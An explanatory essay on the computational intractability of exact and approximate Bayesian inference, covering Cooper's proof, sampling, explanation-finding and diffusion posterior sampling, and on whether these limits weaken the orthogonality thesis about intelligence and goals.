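# Why exact Bayesian inference is intractable, and whether approximations depend on particular domains and goals

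## What is exact Bayesian updating, and why does it suggest that intelligence is independent of goals?

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing degrees of belief in response to evidence. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace developed it independently in the eighteenth century, and it is now used both as a statistical method and as a model of ideal reasoning. The rule is the same whether the question concerns a tumour, a chess opening or the age of a rock, and it doesn't refer to what the reasoner wants. An agent that followed it exactly would use the same method to learn about every subject, and could use the results for any goal. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its goals might be.

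For most realistic models, however, the exact Bayesian calculation is too long for anyone to finish. People, animals and computer programs use approximations instead, and an approximation is fast only because it omits or assumes something. It may assume a certain kind of environment, or omit whatever a certain kind of agent doesn't need. If all workable reasoning is like that, an all-purpose reasoner that is indifferent to the answer is a poor guide to the minds that could actually exist.

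### One update, worked through

Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who attend a screening clinic have a certain cancer. The clinic's test comes back positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and for 10 per cent of those who don't. A patient tests positive. How likely is she to have the cancer?

The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence arrives, here 0.01 for cancer and 0.99 for no cancer. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, here 0.80 and 0.10. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence is taken into account.

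| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a positive test | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| No cancer | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.925 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.107 | 1 |

The answer is about 7.5 per cent, which many people find surprisingly low. Out of 1,000 people at the clinic, 10 have the cancer and 8 of them test positive, but 99 of the 990 people without it also test positive. So only 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the cancer.

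In symbols, with $h$ for a hypothesis and $e$ for the evidence:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The denominator, 0.107 in the example, is the *normalising sum*. It has one term for every hypothesis under consideration, and most of the difficulties discussed later come from computing it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) illustrates the same operation in *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014. He pictures a large sheet of paper divided into areas, one for each way the world might be, with larger areas for simpler worlds. An even layer of sand over the sheet represents the prior. Each observation rules out some worlds, so the reasoner scrapes the sand off those areas and spreads it over the remaining ones. At the clinic, the reasoner clears the areas for worlds in which the patient's test came back negative. The total amount of sand stays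 the same, but it collects in fewer areas as evidence accumulates.

*Exact* Bayesian inference means computing the posterior, or some probability that follows from it, with no error from the calculation itself. The inference would still be exact even if the 1 per cent were a bad guess and the clinic had misjudged its test.

### Why the sum gets out of hand

The sum is short when there are only two hypotheses, but a real doctor has to consider many diseases, which can occur together, along with symptoms, habits, age and earlier test results. Thirty yes-or-no variables have $2^{30}$ possible combinations, a little over a billion, and specifying the probability of each combination would take about that many numbers.

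Researchers usually represent such models as *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each variable is a point and arrows run to it from its "parents", the variables it directly depends on. Following the arrows must never lead back to the same variable. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. For example, smoking might be a parent of lung cancer and of bronchitis, and both of those might be parents of a cough. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values. If none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers, so the whole network needs at most 240 numbers instead of about a billion.

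That much shorter description doesn't necessarily make the calculation any faster. To find the probability of one disease given a few symptoms, the obvious method adds up the probabilities of every combination of the unobserved variables, and each additional unobserved variable doubles the work. With 100 of them, the sum has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ terms, and a machine that added a billion billion terms a second would need roughly 40,000 years. Better methods are enormously faster on some networks, but their speed depends on the shape of the diagram.

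An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as $n^3$. It takes *exponential time* if each addition to the problem multiplies the number of steps, as with $2^n$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ of the last paragraph. A problem is *tractable* if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Exponential growth occurs wherever possibilities branch. For example, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) assumes that a chess game has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences, more than there are particles in the universe.

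*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof, like the solution to a sudoku, is hard to find. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists ("P ≠ NP"), but nobody has proved it. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and most of the cases that come up in practice may still be easy.

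### From beliefs to choices

So far the reasoner only has beliefs. To act, it also needs some way of ranking outcomes, and decision theory supplies one in the form of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid e)\, U(a, h)$$

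Here $U(a,h)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ when hypothesis $h$ is true. The ideal agent therefore first computes the posterior, then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The patient now has to decide whether to have a biopsy. Suppose that an undetected cancer would lose her 100 units of utility, that the pain and worry of a biopsy would lose her 5, and that a biopsy catches any cancer in time. Her probability of cancer is 7.5 per cent, so going without the biopsy has an expected loss of 0.075 × 100, or 7.5 units, and she should have the biopsy. Another patient with the same test result dreads the procedure twice as much, so it would lose her 10 units and she should decline. The two women should choose differently even though they agree on the probability of cancer. Somebody who wished the first patient harm would also use that probability, and would try to talk her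 out of the biopsy.

The same posterior works for every utility function because the evidence enters the formula for expected utility only through $P(h \mid e)$. Once an agent has that probability for every hypothesis, going back to the raw evidence cannot change the expected utility of any action, whatever $U$ is. Bayes' rule itself contains no $U$, so a designer could replace one utility function with another without changing any of the agent's beliefs.

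Statisticians often work with a *loss*, which is a utility with the sign reversed. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) explain in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* that because the posterior does not depend on the loss, people usually split decision-making into two steps, inference and then decision, and whoever does the first can ignore the second.

Even in the ideal case, the separation between inference and goals has limits. "Every utility function" has to mean every utility function over outcomes that the model describes. If the patient cares which type of tumour she has, she needs a finer set of hypotheses than "cancer" and "no cancer". An agent's goals also affect which evidence it collects. For example, there is no reason to order an expensive scan if every possible result would lead to the same treatment. But goals don't affect what a given piece of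 evidence supports.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

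Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or good sense about which ends are worth having. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. That indifference may well be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blogger's commentary on Bostrom's book, ties the thesis to this definition, because one might expect a richer kind of intelligence to bring benevolence with it.

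Bostrom notes some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expands on this last point. It says that arguments like Bostrom's support only the weak thesis that hardly any pairing of intelligence and motivation is contradictory or physically impossible. They don't show which pairings are likely or easy to build.

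The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak form, if a goal such as making paperclips is tractable, then some possible agent pursues it. Under the strong form, that agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and pursuing the goal is exactly as hard as working out which policies would achieve it.

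Yudkowsky tests the strong form of the thesis by imagining rich aliens who offer to pay for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would still eat, keep their factories running and do any research that might help. Yudkowsky argues that if this reasoning is manageable for someone who wants the money, it should be just as manageable for an agent that simply likes paperclips. The thesis does not cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

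(The labels are not standard. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), "strong" orthogonality means that nearly any intelligence and goal are compatible in every environment, and "weak" that each pair is compatible in at least one. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have Yudkowsky's meaning.)

The two-step scheme seems to support these claims if we treat it as a blueprint for an agent. Everything that Bostrom calls prediction happens in the first step, which doesn't involve a utility function. The second step searches for the action with the highest expected utility, and this search works the same way whatever the utility function measures. If we replaced "patients cured" with "paperclips", the agent would predict exactly as well as before. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent with arbitrary final goals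 in this way, by generating the utility function at random while keeping the rule "maximise expected utility" fixed.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument. Theorists can already write down formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, and all of these formulas work with any utility function. He concedes that they are wildly impractical. The most advanced ones he knew of in early 2017 took roughly doubly exponential computing time, meaning an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. But he sees no reason why the formulas could be made practical for agents that maximise worthwhile happiness but not for agents that maximise paperclips, and he thinks anyone who rejects orthogonality needs to explain why.

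Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects that classical decision theory assumes from the outset that an agent's knowledge and preferences are independent. The assumption makes the mathematics convenient, but he considers it highly unrealistic for any organism. If he is right, inferring orthogonality from the two-step scheme is circular, because the scheme already assumes it.

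### What a shortcut can exploit

*Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that the ideal Bayesian agent is impossible to make but useful as a standard for judging imperfect ones. The book describes artificial intelligence as a search for shortcuts, "ways of tractably approximating the Bayesian ideal by sacrificing some optimality or generality", that keep enough of both to do well in the domains that matter. This is a striking concession from the best-known defender of orthogonality, because generality was a large part of what made the ideal look neutral between goals.

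A shortcut works when the problem has some *structure*, a regularity that lets a method skip most of the work and still get close to the right answer. How general the shortcut is depends on the structure it exploits.

*General structure* turns up in many domains. One example is sparse dependence, which means that each variable depends directly on only a few others, as is true in most systems. Sparse dependence cut the thirty-variable medical network from a billion numbers to 240, and it would have worked as well for diagnosing a faulty circuit.

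*Domain-specific structure* holds in one class of environments and misleads in others. Suppose a diagnostic program covers thirty diseases and assumes that no patient has more than one at a time. This assumption cuts the possibilities it has to consider from over a billion to 31 (each disease alone, or none). The assumption will seldom cause serious errors among young adults at a walk-in clinic, but the same program would often be wrong on a geriatric ward, where many patients have several illnesses at once.

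*Goal-specific structure* suits one utility function and serves others worse. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power plant operator who is unsure of the plant's temperature. His posterior has a large peak in the safe range and a small one around the critical point, but he has to summarise it with a single bell curve. A curve centred on the large peak describes the most likely temperatures well but puts too little probability above the critical point, so he leaves the plant running when he would have shut it down using the exact posterior. Another bell curve fits the posterior worse overall but puts enough probability above the critical point to give the right decision. An engineer who wanted to estimate the temperature to calibrate a gauge might well prefer the first curve.

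Domain-specific structure is easy to confuse with goal-specific structure, but we can distinguish them by changing the agent's surroundings and its goal separately. If a method breaks down when the surroundings change and the goal stays the same, it relied on the domain. If it breaks down when the goal changes and the surroundings stay the same, it relied on the goal. Knowledge of chess openings is highly domain-specific, since it is useless for diagnosing a cough. Yet it helps both a grandmaster who wants to win and a parent who wants to lose to a six-year-old without the child noticing.

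### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, the case against reading orthogonality off the Bayesian ideal goes like this:

1. Exact updating is infeasible for rich models.
2. Feasible methods succeed only by exploiting structure.
3. That structure is domain-specific.
4. It is also goal-specific.

Therefore, real competence is not *goal-neutral inference*, which forms beliefs by a procedure that does not depend on what the agent wants. The Bayesian picture thus supports the orthogonality thesis less than it seems to.

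Heylighen has recently made a similar argument. An agent that first built a complete, value-free model of its surroundings and then evaluated every possible course of action would have too many possibilities to consider, as the chess figures suggest. Practical problem-solvers instead use heuristics, rules of thumb that discard most options unexamined, and he observes that these tend to depend on the type of problem and transfer poorly. About the only general heuristic he recognises is hill-climbing, or repeatedly taking whichever next step looks like an improvement. But to know what counts as an improvement, an agent needs values that apply to each small step as well as to the final result. He describes values as "relevance filters" that determine what an agent notices and thinks about, and concludes that orthogonality fails for any intelligence that has to cope with the real world.

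The number of possible actions explodes in chess, so his argument concerns the second step of the scheme, searching for the best choice, whereas premise 1 concerns the first step, working out what is true. It is unsurprising that an agent's goals shape its search for a plan, since a plan always has a goal. The claim that goals must also shape the agent's beliefs about the world is more surprising, and it requires premise 4 to hold for inference itself.

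Heylighen's conclusion is also the stronger one. The four premises, if true, would remove one argument for the orthogonality thesis, but others could still support it, such as Yudkowsky's aliens or the variety of possible minds. Some of the premises could also be true without the others. If the first three are true and premise 4 is false, an agent would reason well about some subjects and badly about others, but any knowledge it had would be equally useful to a doctor and a poisoner.

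## How hard is exact updating, and does settling for an approximate answer help?

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This result is the main formal support for the premise that exact updating is infeasible for rich models. His short proof shows where the difficulty comes from, which matters once the reasoner is willing to accept an approximate answer.

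### A logic puzzle in the form of a network

Huggins (2013) outlines the proof in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A Bayesian network can encode any problem of *Boolean satisfiability*, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula, built with "and", "or" and "not", makes the formula true. A fast method for inference would therefore solve all of these problems quickly too. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so inference must be too.

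Take the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)$$

which reads "$x_1$ or $x_2$, and also not-$x_1$ or $x_3$". Each bracket is a *clause*. To turn the formula into a network, start with three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ that have no parents and are each true with probability 1/2, like three fair coins. Then add a node for each clause. The node $C_1$ has $X_1$ and $X_2$ as parents, and its table makes it true with probability 1 if at least one of them is true and with probability 0 otherwise. $C_2$ has $X_1$ and $X_3$ as parents and treats the second clause in the same way. Finally, add a node $V$ with the two clause nodes as parents, which is true exactly when both of them are. The coins are the only source of chance in this network, and everything else follows from them by logic.

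| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | **true** |
| false | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
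| true | true | true | true | true | **true** |

Each row has probability 1/8 and $V$ is true in four of them, so the probability that $V$ is true is 4/8, or 1/2.

The same construction works for a formula with any number of variables $n$. Each assignment has probability $1/2^n$, so the probability that $V$ is true is above zero exactly when at least one assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could compute that probability in polynomial time could therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

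The translation also has to be quick, so the network's tables must stay small. If the final node had every clause node as a parent, a formula with 400 clauses would need a table with $2^{400}$ rows. Course notes from the University of Illinois avoid this by joining the clauses one at a time. One node combines the first two clauses, the next combines that result with the third, and so on. This turns a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses into a network that needs only about 4,900 numbers, although its coins can fall in $2^{100}$ ways. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) uses a variant with one node for each "and", "or" and "not", which handles formulas that don't come in clauses and gives no node more than two parents.

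### Why inference is a counting problem

In the example, the probability of 1/2 reveals that some assignment satisfies the formula, but it also reveals how many do, because half of eight is four. In general,

$$P(V = \text{true}) = \frac{\#\varphi}{2^n}$$

where $\#\varphi$ is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula $\varphi$. So exact inference counts solutions, which looks like a bigger job than finding one.

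Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that NP-hardness sets only a lower limit on a problem's difficulty. The class *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions something has, where a computer can check each proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in #P is *#P-complete* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-complete, so exact inference, which can be used to do this counting, is at least as hard as any problem in #P.

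The formula above illustrates the gap between finding one satisfying assignment and counting them all. Both of its clauses have two variables, and algorithms can decide whether such formulas are satisfiable in time proportional to their length. A formula without any "not" is easier still, since setting every variable to true satisfies it. Yet Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the satisfying assignments is intractable even for formulas without "not", and even with tight limits on clause length and on how often each variable appears. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, use Roth's work to show that inference stays hard even with no evidence and only two layers, with fair coins above and "or" nodes below.

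Asking only whether a probability exceeds some threshold, such as the point at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile, doesn't help much either. Kwisthout reports that this question is *PP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. In the example exactly half do, so the answer is no, but one more satisfying assignment would make it yes. With 100 variables, one assignment changes the probability by $2^{-100}$, and detecting that change by sampling random assignments would take on the order of $2^{200}$ samples. Kwisthout also cites Toda's theorem, which shows that a machine with instant answers to such questions could efficiently solve every problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, an endless series of problem classes that starts with P and NP.

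But some questions about a hard network are easy. Before any evidence arrives, the probability that $X_1$ is true is 1/2 by construction, whatever the formula. Counting is necessary only for questions about $V$, or about the coins once the reasoner knows that $V$ is true. Huggins remarks that it matters which conditional probabilities one wants. An agent's goals help determine which ones it wants, so two agents with the same network and the same evidence could face very different amounts of work.

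### Two meanings of "close enough"

Few decisions need an exact probability. The patient at the screening clinic should have a biopsy whether her probability of cancer is 7.5 or 7.9 per cent, so a rough figure is enough. How rough it can be depends on how one measures the error.

Suppose that the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $v$. The estimate has *absolute* error at most $\varepsilon$ if

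$$p - \varepsilon \le v \le p + \varepsilon$$

and *relative* error at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{p}{1+\varepsilon} \le v \le p\,(1+\varepsilon).$$

The choice between absolute and relative error matters little for a probability near 1/2 but a lot for a rare event. If an engineer estimates the yearly chance of a dam failure at one in a million when it is really one in a hundred, her absolute error is less than 0.01, but her estimate is ten thousand times too low.

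A relative approximation must be exactly zero when $p$ is zero, because both bounds are then zero, and it must be above zero whenever $p$ is. Even a very loose relative approximation to the probability that $V$ is true would therefore tell us whether the formula has a solution, so computing such an approximation is NP-hard.

Absolute approximation looks much more promising, because of *forward sampling*. The reasoner simulates the network from the top down, picking a value for each variable according to its table and the values already picked for its parents. After many runs, she uses the share of runs in which $V$ came out true as her estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability at least 19 times out of 20. That number doesn't depend on how many variables the network has or on its shape. If only one of $2^{100}$ assignments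 satisfies the formula, the estimate will almost certainly be zero. That is well within 0.01 of the truth, but it is useless to somebody who wants to know whether a solution exists.

Forward sampling is thus a fast approximation that assumes nothing about the domain. If updating were no harder than forward sampling, the argument that feasible reasoners must exploit special structure would fail.

### What goes wrong when evidence arrives

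Forward sampling estimates the prior probability of an event, but updating requires its probability given the evidence. *Rejection sampling* extends the method to estimate this. The reasoner simulates complete cases from the prior, discards those that disagree with the evidence, and estimates the probability from the rest. This works well at the screening clinic because more than a tenth of the simulated patients test positive and are kept.

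Now suppose that the evidence consists of 30 independent findings, each with probability 1/2. A simulated case matches all of them with probability $2^{-30}$, so the reasoner keeps roughly one case in a billion. To collect 18,400 usable cases she needs about $2 \times 10^{13}$ simulations, which would take 230 days at a million a second. Each additional finding doubles the expected time, so with ten more it would take more than 600 years.

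Estimating the two parts of Bayes' rule separately doesn't help either. Forward sampling can estimate the numerator and the normalising sum to within 0.01 each, but when both are around a billionth, those estimates are too imprecise to give their ratio. It can also be hard to tell how long to keep sampling. The number of trials needed for a good relative estimate grows as the probability shrinks, and it is finite only if the probability isn't zero. Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that deciding whether this number is finite is NP-hard.

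Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, on the usual assumptions, no approximation method can be fast and reliable on every network, though a cleverer one might waste less than rejection sampling. Huggins explains that approximating conditional probabilities with a deterministic algorithm is NP-hard, whether the error is absolute or relative. A randomised algorithm that succeeds with high probability can't run in polynomial time either, unless NP is contained in *RP*, the class of problems with fast randomised algorithms that are never wrong when they answer "yes". Most theorists think that containment is about as unlikely as P = NP.

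For absolute error, the theorem applies whenever the permitted error is below 0.5, a limit that the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* also gives. If an error of 0.5 is allowed, the problem becomes trivial, because a program that always answers "0.5" is never wrong by more than that.

Even an estimate with an error of 0.4 can be hard to get, because somebody with such an estimator could use it to solve logic puzzles. She builds Cooper's network for a formula, sets $V$ to true as the evidence, and estimates the probability that $X_1$ is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real posterior must be above 0, so some satisfying assignment has $x_1$ true, and she fixes $x_1$ as true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real posterior must be below 1, so some satisfying assignment has $x_1$ false, and she fixes it as false. She then simplifies the formula and moves on to $x_2$. When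 she has fixed every variable, she checks whether the result satisfies the formula, and if it doesn't, no assignment does.

In the three-variable example, the posterior of $x_1$ given that $V$ is true is 1/2, because $x_1$ is true in two of the four satisfying assignments. Suppose the estimator returns 0.7. She fixes $x_1$ as true, and the second clause now requires $x_3$ to be true, so the posterior of $x_3$ is 1. An estimator with an error of at most 0.4 must then return at least 0.6, so she correctly fixes $x_3$ as true. An estimator can therefore be wrong about the probabilities by as much as 0.4 and still lead to a solution in $n$ rounds.

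Cooper's network uses tables full of zeros and ones, which matters for approximation. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, observe that approximation is hard even with a single piece of evidence, but only for networks that may contain *extreme* conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without them, they give a randomised algorithm that is provably fast. Huggins concludes that determinism makes approximation hard, since a network needs nearly certain links to imitate logic. So the theorem rules out a single fast method with a guarantee for all networks, but not good approximations for a large and natural class of them.

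Weakening the guarantee in other ways does not always make the problem easier. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* examines several relaxed versions of counting that people use because they expect them to be easier, and shows that a number of them bring no real gain in efficiency, at least in terms of computational complexity.

### Looking for the best explanation instead

Instead of calculating probabilities, a reasoner could also look for the single most probable explanation of the evidence. Doctors often do something like this when they settle on a diagnosis. Kwisthout uses a small medical network in which a patient has severe headaches and a poor memory, but a brain scan finds no tumour. The most probable combination is that the patient has neither metastatic cancer nor Paget's disease, a bone disorder. Finding such a combination means comparing candidates, and dividing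 them all by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the normalising sum might seem unnecessary.

She can skip that sum, but she still has exponentially many candidates to compare. Shimony's paper *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) showed that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard, even for various restricted network shapes. Kwisthout adds that the problem remains NP-hard when every variable is binary and no variable has more than two parents or two children.

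Nor does it help to accept an explanation that is merely good. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, separates several things that "good" might mean here:

- **Nearly as probable.** Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is within any constant factor of the best one's. A guarantee of being at most a million times less probable is as much out of reach as a guarantee of being at most twice less. This holds for binary variables with at most three parents each, and without any evidence.
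- **Similar in content.** It is NP-hard to guarantee that an explanation agrees with the best one on even a single variable.
- **Highly ranked.** For any fixed number, such as 10 or 1,000, it is NP-hard to guarantee an explanation among that many of the most probable ones.
- **Probably right.** A randomised search that usually finds the best explanation can't be fast in general either, on standard assumptions. But it can sometimes be fast when the best explanation is much more probable than not, even in networks where exact methods are hopeless.

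The last of these is the only one for which Kwisthout finds a tractable case that doesn't require the network to have a simple shape. That case requires the evidence to point clearly to one answer.

Banning extreme probabilities makes conditional probabilities easier to approximate, but it doesn't make exact explanations easier to find when the network has *intermediate* variables, which the reasoner neither observes nor wants to explain. The reasoner then has to search over explanations and, for each one, sum over the intermediate variables. Kwisthout reports Park and Darwiche's result that this combined problem remains just as hard when every probability in the network is close to 1/2.

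These results have caused some disagreement in cognitive science, where many researchers model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. A common reply is that the brain only approximates exact inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that an intractable Bayesian model is usually intractable to approximate as well. They accept that researchers often run approximate algorithms that are fast and accurate, but argue that the models cover a much wider range of inputs than the algorithms can handle. The algorithms do well on inputs for which the computation was tractable anyway. In their view, a modeller who claims tractability should identify those inputs and give some reason to think that people mostly encounter them.

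This is close to the premise that feasible methods succeed only by exploiting structure. If P ≠ NP, any fast inference method must fail on some networks, so when it succeeds on the ones an agent encounters, those networks share some property that is missing from the ones where it fails. But the theorems don't show whether that property is specific to one domain. Networks without extreme probabilities, for example, could occur in medicine, geology or economics.

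### Are these only contrived cases?

One objection is that the hardness theorems describe the worst case, and nobody meets Cooper's networks in ordinary life. A theorist can build a hard network by encoding a difficult logic problem in it, but a doctor diagnosing patients doesn't face such problems. If the hard cases are rare and artificial, a fast method that fails only on them would be good enough in practice.

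This is a serious objection to relying on NP-hardness alone. But cryptographers need problems that are hard in nearly every case, because a code that is only rarely hard to break is useless. Their work suggests a kind of world in which almost any feasible reasoner would fail.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a short, fast program that turns a small number of random bits, the *seed*, into a much longer string of bits. The generator is *secure* if no efficient test can distinguish its output from fair coin flips noticeably better than chance. In a simple example world, a secure generator with a 128-bit seed determines whether a light is on or off each minute. An agent could memorize the program, which would fit on a page, but it doesn't know the seed.

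An exact Bayesian begins with equal probability on each of the $2^{128}$ seeds, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Each observation eliminates roughly half of those that remain. After 128 minutes about one wrong seed remains, and after 140 minutes the chance that any remain is around one in 4,000. From then on, the exact Bayesian predicts the light almost perfectly.

A feasible agent has the same observations, but it can't try every seed. At a billion billion seeds a second, that would take about eleven trillion years. If the generator is secure, no efficient shortcut can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance either. Suppose an efficient program predicted the next bit correctly 55 per cent of the time. Somebody could then tell the generator's output from real coin flips by checking whether the program's predictions succeed 55 per cent of the time or only 50. A secure generator is one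 whose output no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips in this way, so no such program can exist.

Unlike Cooper's construction, this world is hard for nearly every seed, so the agent is unlikely to get an easy case. It also has a very short description, which matters because people often suggest that simplicity makes the world predictable. An ideal reasoner that favours short programs, as in *Solomonoff induction*, would soon learn to predict the light, but an efficient reasoner with the same preference would not.

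The argument assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on a typical output. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since a computer can do it quickly but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but they might not exist even if P ≠ NP. The theory also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the security of any particular 128-bit generator is a separate assumption, though banks rely on similar assumptions every day.

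A rough converse also holds for any world that an efficient process generates from random choices. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could usually find random choices that fit the observations so far, then run the process forward from them to predict what happens next. So one-way functions, or something very like them, are the only obstacle to efficient prediction on average in such worlds.

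The feasible agent can still assign a probability of 1/2 to each new state of the light. This belief is well calibrated, and the agent does as well as any other feasible agent. Different goals wouldn't help it, since an agent that wanted the light on would have the same difficulty as one that wanted it off.

### Hard posteriors from an easy prior

The same idea applies beyond the toy example of the blinking light to *diffusion models*, a machine-learning technique in everyday use. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic image, or other data, appears. At each step a neural network estimates the *score*, the direction in which the image would become more probable. Popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way. In Bayesian terms, the model has learned a prior over images and can sample from it quickly.

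Researchers often don't need to compute any probabilities and only want a typical sample from the posterior. For example, an MRI scanner takes far fewer measurements than there are pixels in the finished scan, so many different scans would fit the data. A sample from the posterior is a scan that fits the measurements and is also realistic according to the prior. Sampling from the posterior may be hard even when sampling from the prior is easy.

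Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that, if one-way functions exist, a diffusion model can sample quickly from some distributions for which every posterior sampler takes *superpolynomial* time, longer than any fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even if the sampler only has to be roughly right for most measurements.

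They start with a simple distribution over pairs $(s, f(s))$, where $s$ is a random string of bits and $f$ is a one-way function. Drawing such pairs is easy. But if a measurement reveals only $f(s)$, a sample from the posterior must be a complete pair that matches it. Drawing that sample requires finding a string that $f$ turns into the observed one, which means reversing $f$.

If a neural network could not represent the scores of this distribution, the difficulty would have nothing to do with updating. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by encoding each bit of $f(s)$ in the position of a row of narrow spikes under a bell curve, with the spikes shifted sideways by half a gap for one value of the bit. At high noise levels, the spikes blur into an ordinary bell curve and the bit disappears, so the scores are simple. At low noise levels, the possible strings $s$ are so far apart that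 the network only needs to account for the nearest one. A network of moderate size can handle both ranges. But a measurement with very little noise still reveals where the spikes are, and therefore $f(s)$.

They also show that rejection sampling gives accurate posterior samples on a diffusion model, but takes time exponential in the number of measurements, just as it did with the 30 findings. The best known attacks on many candidate one-way functions also take exponential time. If some one-way functions do require exponential time to reverse, then on some distributions no method can be much faster than rejection sampling, even though it was a bad method for the reasoner who kept one simulated case in a billion.

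Updating can be hard even when the prior is simple. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a result by Bruna and Han in which the prior is uniform over the corners of a high-dimensional cube, equivalent to a row of independent fair coins. Conditioning on the evidence turns this prior into an *Ising model*, a physics model of interacting magnets, which is hard to sample from. Cooper's network also began with fair coins, and the difficulty again came from the evidence.

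Gupta and colleagues observe that people routinely get decent results from approximate posterior samplers, so the data used in practice must differ in some way from the hard examples. They argue that any theory explaining this success will have to make assumptions about the distribution of the data.

*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) takes up that idea and suggests that the difficulty may lie entirely in finding the right region of an enormous space. Given a rough estimate already close to the true answer, its method can draw good posterior samples nearby, and a version of the one-way example becomes easy. But in that example a rough estimate of $s$ already determines $s$, so the estimate would be as hard to get as $s$ itself. For medical scans, older reconstruction methods may provide a rough estimate, but they have assumptions of their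 own.

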